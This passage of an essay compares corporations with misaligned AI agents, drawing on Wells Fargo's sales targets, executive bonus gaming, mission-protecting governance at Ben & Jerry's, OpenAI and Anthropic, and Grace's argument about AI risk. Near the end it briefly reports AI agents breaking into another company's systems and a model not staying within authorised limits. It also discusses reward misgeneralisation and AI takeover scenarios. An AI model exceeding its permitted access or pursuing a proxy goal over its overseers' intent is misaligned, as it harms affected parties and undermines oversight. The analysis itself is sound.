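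*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) called the legal destruction of shareholder value "pervasive, perhaps even a routine way of doing business". Its evidence came from a survey that only about a tenth of the executives approached answered, and what people tell a survey may differ from what they do. A later survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and two colleagues asked 375 finance chiefs about outright misrepresentation. IR Impact reported the result in *One in five firms intentionally misrepresents earnings, say CFOs* (2016). That figure is the finance chiefs' estimate of other people's conduct, not a count of proven cases.

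Bonus plans leave better evidence, because companies publish the goals. A typical plan pays nothing below a threshold, more as results approach a target, and no more above a maximum. Say an officer will receive $500,000 if profit reaches $90 million, and in December the company is heading for $89.9 million. If she cancels $100,000 of research that would have brought in $300,000 later, the company loses a net $200,000 on the research and she gains $500,000.

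Bennett, Bettis and colleagues (2017), in *Compensation goals and firm performance*, looked for signs of such behaviour in the pay of American executives. If nobody did anything special to reach a goal, about as many firms should just miss it as just beat it, but the researchers found that far more just beat it. According to Washington University in St. Louis, where two of them worked, many firms hit the target exactly or beat it by a penny a share, and very few fell a penny short.

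The draft of *Compensation goals and firm performance* (2016) covers 5,810 grants of cash, shares or options that 974 firms made to their chief executives between 1998 and 2012. Firms that had just beaten an earnings-per-share goal used accruals (accounting entries that record income or costs before the cash changes hands) more than firms that had just missed one. They also tended to spend less on research. Firms just above a profit goal spent less on selling and administration.

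The researchers warn that this comparison doesn't establish cause, since the two groups of firms may differ in other ways. Officers might also work unusually hard when a goal is within reach. But results did not cluster around goals that compared a firm with its rivals. We would expect this if officers were adjusting their figures, because they can't know in advance exactly how well the rivals will do. Gopalan (2017), one of the researchers, reports in his summary, *Compensation Goals and Firm Performance*, that results did not cluster around sales goals either, and suggests that a shortfall in sales is harder to make up than a shortfall in profit.

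Results cluster above both the threshold and the target, although pay usually doesn't jump at the target. One possible reason is that boards set a higher target after a very good year. Another is that boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive who misses the target, even after adjusting for the firm's performance. Two chief executives whose firms earn the same profit could therefore face different risks of dismissal if their boards set different targets.

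### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Some schemes affect thousands of employees as well as the officers. The best-documented case is the American bank Wells Fargo, whose independent directors' *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes what went wrong.

Wells Fargo wanted each customer to hold as many of its products as possible, such as checking accounts, savings accounts and credit cards. Bankers call this cross-selling. Richard Kovacevich had started a cross-selling programme at Norwest, and he brought it to Wells Fargo when the two banks merged in 1998. John Stumpf, who had worked at Norwest since 1982, succeeded him as chief executive in 2007 and kept the programme. After Wells Fargo merged with another bank, Wachovia, the sales culture spread to Wachovia's branches.

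Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for its sales targets. People in the bank called the targets "50/50" plans because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Bankers who missed their targets risked humiliation, poor reviews and sometimes their jobs.

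Some employees opened accounts without asking the customer. Others signed up their relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. The bank tried to measure quality as well, but some employees gamed those measures too. When it tracked how many new accounts customers put money into, some employees moved customers' money between accounts, or briefly deposited their own, to make the new ones look active. When it surveyed customers about the service, some entered false telephone numbers so that the bank couldn't reach anyone who might complain.

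Opening accounts that customers didn't want also made the next year's targets harder to meet, because employees had to open even more accounts to show growth. Customers put money into about 90% of new accounts in 2005 but fewer than 80% in 2012. From 2008 onwards, this share dropped every January, when the bank ran a special sales campaign. Bankers often held back accounts in December to count them towards the January targets.

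Employees who admitted misconduct usually blamed the pressure to meet targets and rarely mentioned bonuses. The finance executives in the survey also put their careers ahead of their bonuses, so a pay formula may cover only part of what a company rewards. In the earlier example, a seller who feared dismissal might open accounts all day even without a commission.

The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices in 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. The bank reduced its targets a little but kept them. It dismissed about 5,300 people for improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016. On 8 September 2016 it settled with the city and two federal regulators. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, it agreed to pay $185 million over practices that had led employees to open as many as 2.1 million unauthorised accounts. Five days later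 the bank announced that it would abolish the sales targets, which it did on 1 October. Stumpf resigned on 12 October.

### Whose goal was it?

The pursuit of cross-selling thus survived a change of chief executive. The bank later dropped the sales targets without changing its chief executive, although Tolstedt had left the branch network two months before. Cross-selling was evidently more than one chief executive's personal aim. But Stumpf had spent a long career in the organisation that encouraged it, and he believed in it as firmly as Kovacevich had. Promotion from within can preserve a goal by supplying officers who already share it.

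The staff changed much faster than the officers. Between 2011 and 2015, at least 30% of the branch network's employees left each year, which means many of those opening unwanted accounts can't have been there long. Managers taught them how to do it, and took their methods with them when they moved. One East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to tell customers that a debit card came with their account. Nelson and Winter's routines would spread in much the same way.

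It is less clear that the bank was pursuing profit. Unwanted accounts cost it money, and its regional managers complained about them repeatedly. The accounts hardly raised even the cross-selling figure. The bank reported about six products per household at the figure's peak, and removing every suspect account would have lowered that by at most 0.04.

But Tolstedt credited the sales model with the branches' success, and she and Raphaelson feared that discouraging bad accounts would also lose them good ones. Witnesses recalled Raphaelson arguing that it was acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. These officers may have wanted profit and been wrong about how to get it. The bank readily dropped the targets once they had become ruinous, which supports this reading. However, regulators had just forced it to act, so we can't tell whether lost profit alone would have been enough.

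The best description depends on what we want to predict. Someone who knew a branch's sales target could have predicted that the branch would open too many accounts in January, and knowing what Stumpf or the shareholders wanted would have added little. Knowing what the bank's senior officers believed about profit would have been more useful for predicting whether the bank would keep the targets for another ten years. The scheme directed what staff did, but the bank kept it only while those officers thought it worked.

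### Paying the people who are meant to say no

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly thinks that pay also explains why officers fail to restrain corporations. In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (O'Reilly, 2023), he takes up Stross's description of corporations as slow AIs and argues that we have ordered them to increase profits and shareholder value. Human executives and directors are supposed to keep this pursuit within bounds. But companies pay them in stock options, which gives them "the same reward function as the machine they are asked to govern". (In machine learning, a reward function is the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training.)

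This plausibly explains why an officer might approve a profitable but harmful product, but it explains Wells Fargo less well. Stumpf gave up about $41 million in share awards because of the scandal, so his pay would have given him a strong reason to stop the practices if he had understood the danger. He was told that the bank dismissed about 1% of its branch staff for improper sales each year, and took this as proof that the other 99% were behaving well.

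If officers pursue the share price because companies reward them for it, as O'Reilly argues, different rewards might lead them, and so the corporation, to pursue something else. O'Reilly seems to accept this, since he wants companies to treat profit as a means to other goals. His account therefore makes "the machine" less independent of the people in charge than the phrase suggests.

### When the mission and the reward conflict

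Wells Fargo's directors found a growing conflict between the bank's sales targets and its statement of vision and values. Kokotajlo considers several ways such a conflict might develop, both in companies and in AI systems that developers train with rewards. One is a weighted compromise, in which the company always gives some importance to both its mission and profit. Another is what he calls an if-else compromise, in which the company obeys its mission when the mission plainly requires or forbids something, and otherwise does whatever is most profitable.

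The company described earlier has made an if-else compromise, because it would turn to disaster relief only if a disaster struck around it. A district manager at Wells Fargo gave a new employee an almost explicit if-else rule, which was to do "whatever it took to meet numbers unless it was downright unethical".

The effect of such a rule depends largely on who decides what counts as a breach. Kokotajlo expects the reward to influence this decision too, so that a company, or an AI system in training, comes to interpret its principles in the way that least interferes with the rewarded task. Wells Fargo's managers made convenient interpretations of this kind. They called unwanted products "slippage", a normal cost of retailing, and for years they took harm to customers to mean only fees and penalties. They therefore didn't count an unauthorised account as harm if it cost the customer nothing,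 and could keep believing that the bank put customers first.

Kokotajlo also suggests that a system may come to pursue something that merely went along with success while it was learning. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the network went past it to the corner. Something similar may have happened with cross-selling at Wells Fargo. Customers who are happy with their bank tend to use more of its products, so the number of products sold was a reasonable guide to success until employees began to raise it without making customers happy. But people in a bank, unlike the network, can notice when a target no longer tracks success. Tolstedt herself had warned Stumpf in 2004 that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble".

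### Boards can change the scheme

Defenders of the individualist view can reply that people design pay schemes and can rewrite them. Directors approve the officers' pay, and officers design the schemes for everyone else. There are also well-known ways to improve these schemes. Gopalan recommends that boards use several measures instead of one, let pay rise smoothly instead of in jumps, and compare the company with its rivals. After the scandal, Wells Fargo raised basic pay in its branches and linked bonuses to customer service.

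Abolishing goals has a drawback too. The investor Warren Buffett supports explicit goals because managers without them can wait to see how the year turns out and then call the result a success. And whatever a board does about bonuses, it can't abolish analysts' forecasts.

A board also has to know what a scheme is doing. Wells Fargo's directors say they did not learn that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people until it settled with the regulators. When the board's risk committee asked for the total across the branch network in May 2015, managers gave it a figure of 230. The directors accept that they should have demanded more detail after the first warnings in 2014. However, they were judging their own board, and Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, thought their report had failed to get at the root causes.

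Closer attention did help while the targets were still in force. After 2013, as the bank eased the targets and watched sales more carefully, the share of new accounts that customers put money into rose, and it was above 95% by 2016. For more than a decade, the people with the power to change the scheme had seen little reason to. When directors intervene, they need a standard for choosing a replacement. As O'Reilly points out, companies often pay directors in stock options too, so a board that replaces sales targets with customer service may still judge customer service by its effect on the share price.

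## Do corporations defend their goals against change?

People who argue that AI poses risks expect an agent to resist attempts to change its goals. A corporation can resist only if people act for it, so the evidence comes from charters, share structures and court cases in which people tried to lock in a corporation's goals, sometimes beyond their own lifetimes. These people may have been protecting the corporation's goals, or just their own control over it.

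### What the law fixes and leaves open

In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the best-known judgment on what a corporation is for, the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit. Directors may choose how to pursue that end, but their discretion "does not extend to a change in the end itself". By 1916 the Ford Motor Company had a surplus of about $112 million. Henry Ford, who held 58% of the shares, stopped paying large special dividends. He planned to build a bigger plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, and said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. John and Horace Dodge, brothers who held 10% of the shares and made cars of their own, sued, and the court ordered a dividend of about $19 million.

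Taken literally, this would fix a corporation's goal permanently. But the court also let Ford go ahead with the new plant, because judges are not business experts. Later that year he bought out all the other shareholders, which left no minority to sue him. The judgment had protected the Dodges' claim to a share of the money, which they gave up when they sold.

Courts usually leave directors even more freedom. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, unless a challenger shows otherwise. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs complained that the team's president, Philip Wrigley, was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court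 dismissed the case. But the rule protected Wrigley's preference only while he was in charge. His family sold the team in 1981, and the new owner installed lights in 1988.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court considered whether people who control a company may protect their aims after they die. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster controlled craigslist, a website that charged for very few of its classified advertisements. The auction company eBay owned 28% of it and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the holding of anyone who bought too many shares. They said they wanted to stop eBay from turning craigslist into an ordinary profit-seeking business after their deaths. The court accepted that they sincerely opposed maximising profit, but held that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation could not use a poison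 pill to defend that policy. They still held a majority of the shares, so they could go on running the site much as before, but they could not use the pill to bind their successors.

Delaware has since created the public benefit corporation for founders with such aims. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others the business affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) points out that neither the statute nor the courts explain how to strike this balance, so directors could give profit a weight of a third or a fifth. A court will accept any informed and disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment would approve, and the intended beneficiaries cannot sue.

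The public benefit corporation form permits directors to sacrifice profit for a mission but gives the mission little protection from directors who are unwilling to do so. Owners can also abandon the form. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was a public benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year before returning to the ordinary form (Gadinis 2026, lecture slides), and Musk was in charge throughout.

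### Devices that keep people in control

Founders often keep control through dual-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and the public holds 90 million with one vote each. She owns 10% of the company but has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or 53%, so she can elect the board whatever the other owners want. Her shares protect the company's mission only as long as she believes in it, because she can use the same votes to change it. Under many charters, these shares become ordinary ones when the founder dies or sells them, so the mission loses their protection once she is gone.

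A staggered board delays a change of control, which helps directors who are protecting their seats as much as those who are protecting a mission. If shareholders elect three of nine directors each year, someone who buys most of the shares must usually win two annual elections to control the board. In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found that an effective staggered board raised the chance that the target of a hostile bid would stay independent from 34% to 61%.

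Ownership by a foundation, as at Carlsberg, depends less on any individual. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Fried and Reiter argue that neither owner's mission conflicts with profit. Hershey's trustees have a duty to keep funding a school, and the Danish foundation needs its company's profits to pay for medical research and other good causes.

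Trustees can also decide to sell. Hershey's trustees tried to in 2002 so that the school's money would not depend on one company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction by arguing that a sale could harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. Hershey stayed independent because a public official overruled the people its founder's arrangement had put in charge.

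### Mission guardians at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter looked for companies with a sharper conflict, in which people who choose their own successors can overrule profit-seeking investors for the sake of a mission. They call these people guardians, and know of only three companies that have had them. (Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.)

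| | Guardians | Their powers | Can investors dismiss them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | Nine of the board's eleven directors | Social mission, brand and charitable giving | No, until a disputed rule change in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2019–2025 | Directors of a nonprofit | Control of the whole business | No |
| OpenAI, since October 2025 | Directors of the OpenAI Foundation | Appoint the company's board, and can veto major deals and decisions about safety | No |
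| Anthropic, from 2023 | Up to five trustees | Appoint a majority of the board | Yes, by a large majority of undisclosed size |

Ben & Jerry's is an ice-cream company from Vermont with a reputation for progressive politics. The consumer-goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, took control of finance and operations, and chose the chief executive, but left Ben & Jerry's social mission to independent directors. The arrangement lasted for two decades without an open dispute. According to the directors, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, because closing it would have conflicted with the mission. If so, they defended the mission against an owner who wanted to save money.

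In July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, because the directors thought selling ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with its values. Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live, so the company could not stop selling in the West Bank and continue selling in Israel. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by giving the licensee the rights to keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked.

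Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. The harm to investors is harder to establish. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also just published disappointing results.

It is also unclear whether the directors were defending the company's mission or changing it. The priorities listed in 2000 included sustainability, charity and opposition to genetically modified ingredients, and the articles of incorporation called the mission "nonpartisan". Fried and Reiter therefore think the boycott was not part of it. Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, quotes a different view from co-founder Ben Cohen, who says the dispute is about whether the company "will continue to take stands that not everybody agrees with".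 A charter can preserve a mission's wording, but somebody has to decide what the mission requires, and the new directors chose one another.

Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as a new company, Magnum, in 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on Ben & Jerry's independent directors that counted years already served, which removed the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Former directors are challenging the changes in court, and Ben & Jerry's charitable foundation has joined them (Marrow, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). Magnum says that its changes comply with the merger agreement. In August 2026 a judge dismissed major parts of the case against Unilever (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

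### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". When donations proved too small, its board set up a for-profit company in 2019, capped investors' returns, and dropped that phrase from the mission. The nonprofit's directors kept control and warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

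On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Fried and Reiter think concern about safety was at least part of the reason, but they accept that the directors may simply have disliked him. When a senior officer objected that the directors could not have a duty to let the company die, one of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

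The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is the clearest case in the literature of directors putting a corporation's mission ahead of its survival. The directors held out for five days. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company, offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to follow unless the board resigned and Altman returned. On 22 November the board reinstated him, and all but one of its members agreed to leave. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the leaders most concerned about safety, later left to start competing companies.

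The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not stop the staff from leaving with their expertise. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a law-review article, calls employees who receive shares "superstakeholders" because it predicts they will care more about profit than the mission. Concern for profit may explain the staff's threat to leave, though they may also have been loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong about safety.

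In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have left the nonprofit as a shareholder without control. The investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to approve any such change, insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Under the structure they approved in October 2025, the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation without a profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints its whole board. On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release.

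State officials therefore gave the mission more protection than OpenAI's own plan did. Whether that protection works will depend on how the Foundation's directors use it, and all but one of them also sit on the company's board. Fried and Reiter expect these directors to avoid another confrontation in the short run, because rivals have caught up and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. They are less confident about the directors' successors.

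Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued it for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late and never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives told the court the company had to change to survive in a very expensive industry.

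### Anthropic's trust and who can override it

Anthropic, another AI company, is a public benefit corporation with a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors, and appoint four of the company's seven directors. Some decisions may need the support of either five directors (the threshold is 61%) or a particular director whom investors choose.

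The most important limit on the trust is what Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss them. Fried and Reiter expect this threat to deter trustees from acting as the guardians did at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. They accept that it also weakens the trustees' ability to protect the mission. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, because Anthropic has not published the size of the majority. (Fried and Reiter's text implies that the trust can't veto a change to the company's stated public benefit, while one of their tables lists such a veto.)

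In October 2026 Anthropic published plans to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, its seven founders will jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust will still elect most of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the people who run the company would largely hold a power that Fried and Reiter describe as protecting investors.

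According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' special share will disappear under the plans once most of them have left, and directors will then serve staggered three-year terms. Even if the trust's share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors will have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. This is a serious attempt to make a goal outlast a company's officers. But those provisions require directors only to balance the mission against other interests, and Gadinis points out that nobody has yet seen the trust under stress.

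### When the goal moves and the leaders stay

Anthropic relaxed one of its safety commitments in February 2026, while its founders were still in charge and the trust was still in place. It had previously paused work on models that it could classify as dangerous, but now said it would not do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

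Anthropic could have changed its methods without changing its goal. If it believes that AI will be safer with a careful company among the leaders, pausing alone might undermine that goal. But a company that had come to care mainly about revenue could announce the same change and give the same reason. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to see what Anthropic does when a pause would be expensive and no competitor has a comparable model. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow the development of the most advanced AI unless the rest of the industry does too.

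OpenAI did accept some delays in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it shelved the planned public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

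Delays like these cost money, so they are some evidence that OpenAI's stated concern for safety affects what it does. But a company whose software has just attacked another business also has reason to delay because of lawsuits, regulators and customers. The decisions suggest that OpenAI was acting on a goal, but nobody was trying to change that goal at the time, so they don't show whether OpenAI would defend it.

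### Organisations that outlive their purpose

In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels described how the German Social Democrats built up newspapers, funds and a large paid staff. The officials depended on the party for their living and social position, so they avoided radical action that might lead the government to suppress it. The party, which had begun as a means of replacing capitalism, became an end in itself. Michels's explanation predicts that an organisation will survive because its officials protect their own positions, but that its original goal may be lost even if the same leaders stay.

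Robert Merton described a different process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). Officials learn to follow rules so faithfully that the rules replace the purpose they were meant to serve, which he called the displacement of goals. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship. Officials ruled that he had not lived in the United States continuously for five years, because he had been in Antarctica with an American expedition. The decision was a matter of routine, like the insurer's flood-plain rule, and did not require anyone to gain from it or try to protect the department.

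An organisation can also lose its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its March of Dimes campaign raised money for the research behind Jonas Salk's successful vaccine of 1955. David Sills studied the foundation's volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957) and expected the foundation to find a new cause rather than close. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis. Basil O'Connor was its president from the start until 1972.

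If the foundation's goal was to defeat polio, the organisation survived a change of goal, but if its goal was to protect children from disease, it had finished one task and started another. The new cause was a sensible use of an experienced staff and thousands of volunteers, so we can't infer that they cared only about keeping the foundation going. Some organisations close when their work is done. The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation that the businessman Chuck Feeney set up, gave away about $8 billion and shut in 2020, as he had intended.

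### Mission, survival or money

Missions have lasted where particular people had the power and a reason to enforce them. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had that power for about two decades, and Magnum then changed the rules on who could hold their seats. OpenAI's nonprofit kept control because two attorneys general required it. Neither case shows a mission lasting without such people, and in both cases people within the organisation disagreed about what it should do.

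More people defend a company's survival, because employees and officers usually want to keep their jobs. But its shareholders will often give up its independence for a good price. Boards often promise officers large payments if they lose their jobs in a takeover, partly so that they won't fight a bid that would benefit shareholders. If such a payment ends an officer's resistance, she was probably protecting her income.

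The pursuit of profit persists most widely, though corporations seldom need special devices to protect it. If a company gives up profit, a bidder may try to buy it and reverse the policy, as in Hart and Zingales's example of the polluting company. Minority shareholders may sue, as the Dodges did, or staff who own shares may threaten to leave. Each of these people has a personal reason to push the company back towards profit, and they can do so even if the company has no goal of its own.

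A corporation that defended profit as its own goal would also resist an owner who wanted something else. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave all its voting shares to a trust and its other shares to an environmental nonprofit. The transfer went ahead, with no outside investors who stood to lose from it.

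## Does the comparison with corporations weaken the argument for AI risk?

If corporations are powerful artificial agents whose goals differ from ours, then people have lived with such agents for centuries and survived. Grace uses this to object to the basic argument that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic. She replaces "superhuman AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the argument still seems to work. Since hardly anyone expects corporations to end the world, she suspects the original argument is missing something.

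### The argument with corporations in it

The first premise is that any given corporation will probably be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is valuable to corporations, as it would be in AI systems, and if incoherence is wasteful, a corporation with inconsistent aims has a reason to make them more consistent. The AI version also includes the claim that machine-learning training may produce goal-directed systems by accident, which has no obvious corporate counterpart, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on the parts that don't apply to corporations.

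According to the second premise, the outcomes these corporations want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The reasons are much the same as for AI, though the claim sounds absurd when applied to a brewery. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that covers everything people value. Getting a large system to adopt the goal its designers intended is also hard, as Wells Fargo's sales targets showed. And a goal can be useful for years before it becomes dangerous. Grace's example for AI, which works equally well for a corporation, is "maximize company revenue". An AI might pursue this goal profitably until it had enough influence to harm society openly.

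The third premise is that corporations are far more intelligent than any one person, so those with bad goals could take control of the future from humans, either quickly or by gradually accumulating money and power.

Grace accepts that the argument for AI risk describes real problems with corporations, but says we don't generally think of them as "existentially deadly". Corporations seek power and don't share our goals, but their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad corporations exist, and other organised groups limit the damage. She thinks a world with advanced AI might be similar.

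Our survival alongside corporations so far counts heavily against the idea that such systems are likely to destroy us soon, but not against a small or slowly growing risk. If corporations had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending civilisation each year, we would have about a 74% chance of surviving for 300 years. If the annual risk were one in twenty, our chance of surviving that long would be about one in five million.

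Some people reply that it is too early to conclude that corporations won't destroy us, because they are building advanced AI and would share the blame if it did. But this reply can't defend the argument for AI risk, since it assumes that the AI is dangerous.

### Where the replies break the parallel

Most people who reply to this comparison accept that corporations are fairly safe, and they explain this by denying one of the premises. Each explanation commits them to a claim about how AI will differ from corporations.

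| Why corporations have not ended the world | Premise it denies | What must then be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Their goals are only those of the people in charge | First | It will have goals of its own |
| Their staff and owners don't want a disaster | Second | No such people will be able to stop it |
| They are too small, slow and badly coordinated | Third | It will escape these limits |
| Stronger institutions restrain them | Third | No institution will be strong enough |

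*From Slaves to Synths* (2026), an article on legal personality, gives the first explanation. It argues that the analogy between corporations and AI fails because we can ultimately trace corporate decisions to human agents and shareholders. Most decisions can be traced this way, but that doesn't show that the people involved wanted the result. The three directors and their recall policy are an example. Arbital's point that tobacco executives would balk at killing everyone, themselves included, belongs in the second row. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

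Some defenders of the argument for AI risk accept that corporations are goal-directed in the behavioural sense, but deny that they can outgrow humanity. Even Walmart employs only about two million people, or roughly one in 4,000 worldwide. Its employees only partly share its aims, and coordinating them takes a lot of effort.

These defenders now argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some could overpower everyone, rather than asking what an AI slightly cleverer than the cleverest person could do. Competition makes the tasks given to AI harder. If one political party uses a powerful AI to place its advertisements, for example, the other party needs an AI that can win an election against it. On this version of the argument, we have survived corporations because their abilities level off long before they become that dangerous.

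This change also answers another of Grace's objections. She argues that people are powerful mainly because they share discoveries and work together, not because individuals are clever. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, so we shouldn't expect a single AI somewhat smarter than a person to match it. Such an AI might well be weaker than a large corporation. The comparison with corporations is therefore more reassuring about the first AI systems to surpass individual people than about later ones that might surpass whole societies.

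### What adding people can and cannot do

Whether corporations' abilities level off depends on the task. Arbital says that corporations are superhuman at work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, but not at work that depends on a single line of thought. If a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, it could have found the best player on its staff, but it probably couldn't have played much better than that person.

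Arbital also mentions Kasparov against the World, a 1999 internet chess game in which the champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on each of their side's moves. A vote among strangers is a poor model of a corporation, which could hire a grandmaster and let him decide. But the corporation would then play no better than a grandmaster.

AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence. Corporations are closest to collective superintelligence, which results from combining many minds. They lack speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They also lack quality superintelligence, since ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity, as Einstein did.

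A simple model shows how much a group gains by choosing the best of its members' ideas. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If n people each have one idea, independently of the others, the best will on average have a quality of

100 + 20eₙ,

where eₙ is the average value of the largest of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

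Real groups do worse, because colleagues think alike and managers can't always tell which idea is best. The last column of the table assumes that the quality of any two people's ideas has a correlation of 0.5, and that the manager's errors in judging ideas have a standard deviation of 20.

| People | Best of independent ideas | Idea chosen from similar ones by a fallible manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
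| 2 | 111 | 105 |
| 100 | 150 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 126 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 152 |

A popular version of this model gives lower averages for independent ideas: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. Those figures are too low for a standard deviation of 20 and would fit one between 10 and 12. In both versions, each additional person adds less than the one before. About one person in 1,700 would have an idea as good as the average best from a thousand people, so the group's best idea is still within human reach.

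For a corporation to use a good idea, someone in authority must also recognise it. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win. A company of human Go players would probably have rejected the move if anyone had suggested it.

But the model leaves out how people build on each other's work. If this year's best idea became the average starting point for next year's, a hundred people with independent ideas would gain about 50 points a year instead of 50 points once. Corporations have improved products in this way for generations, so the model underestimates what they can do over a decade. A comment on AISafety.info's article suggests that sufficiently clever organisation might let human-level minds achieve the other kinds of superintelligence too. The model is a better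 guide to strategic decisions, such as whether to merge with a rival, where there may be only one chance to choose.

Arbital says that corporations usually have less strategic sense than their smartest employee. The football teams fit this, since an economist using public records could find better decisions than the teams were making.

### Speed, copies and redesign

A corporation can do many tasks at once but can't think faster than its members. Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, 20 of them on steps that must be done in order. Ten people would need at least 28 days, and a thousand would need just over 20. An AI working alone at ten times human speed would finish in 10 days. A corporation's slowness also gives governments time to react, though DuPont's history shows that they may not use that time.

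Arbital adds that corporations do little to improve their own thinking. Few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time and the prices serve as forecasts. One possible reason is that accurate forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. The Indian textile mills improved a good deal when consultants taught them better methods, but consultants cannot redesign employees' brains. An AI might be able to rewrite its own algorithms and use the improved version to find further improvements.

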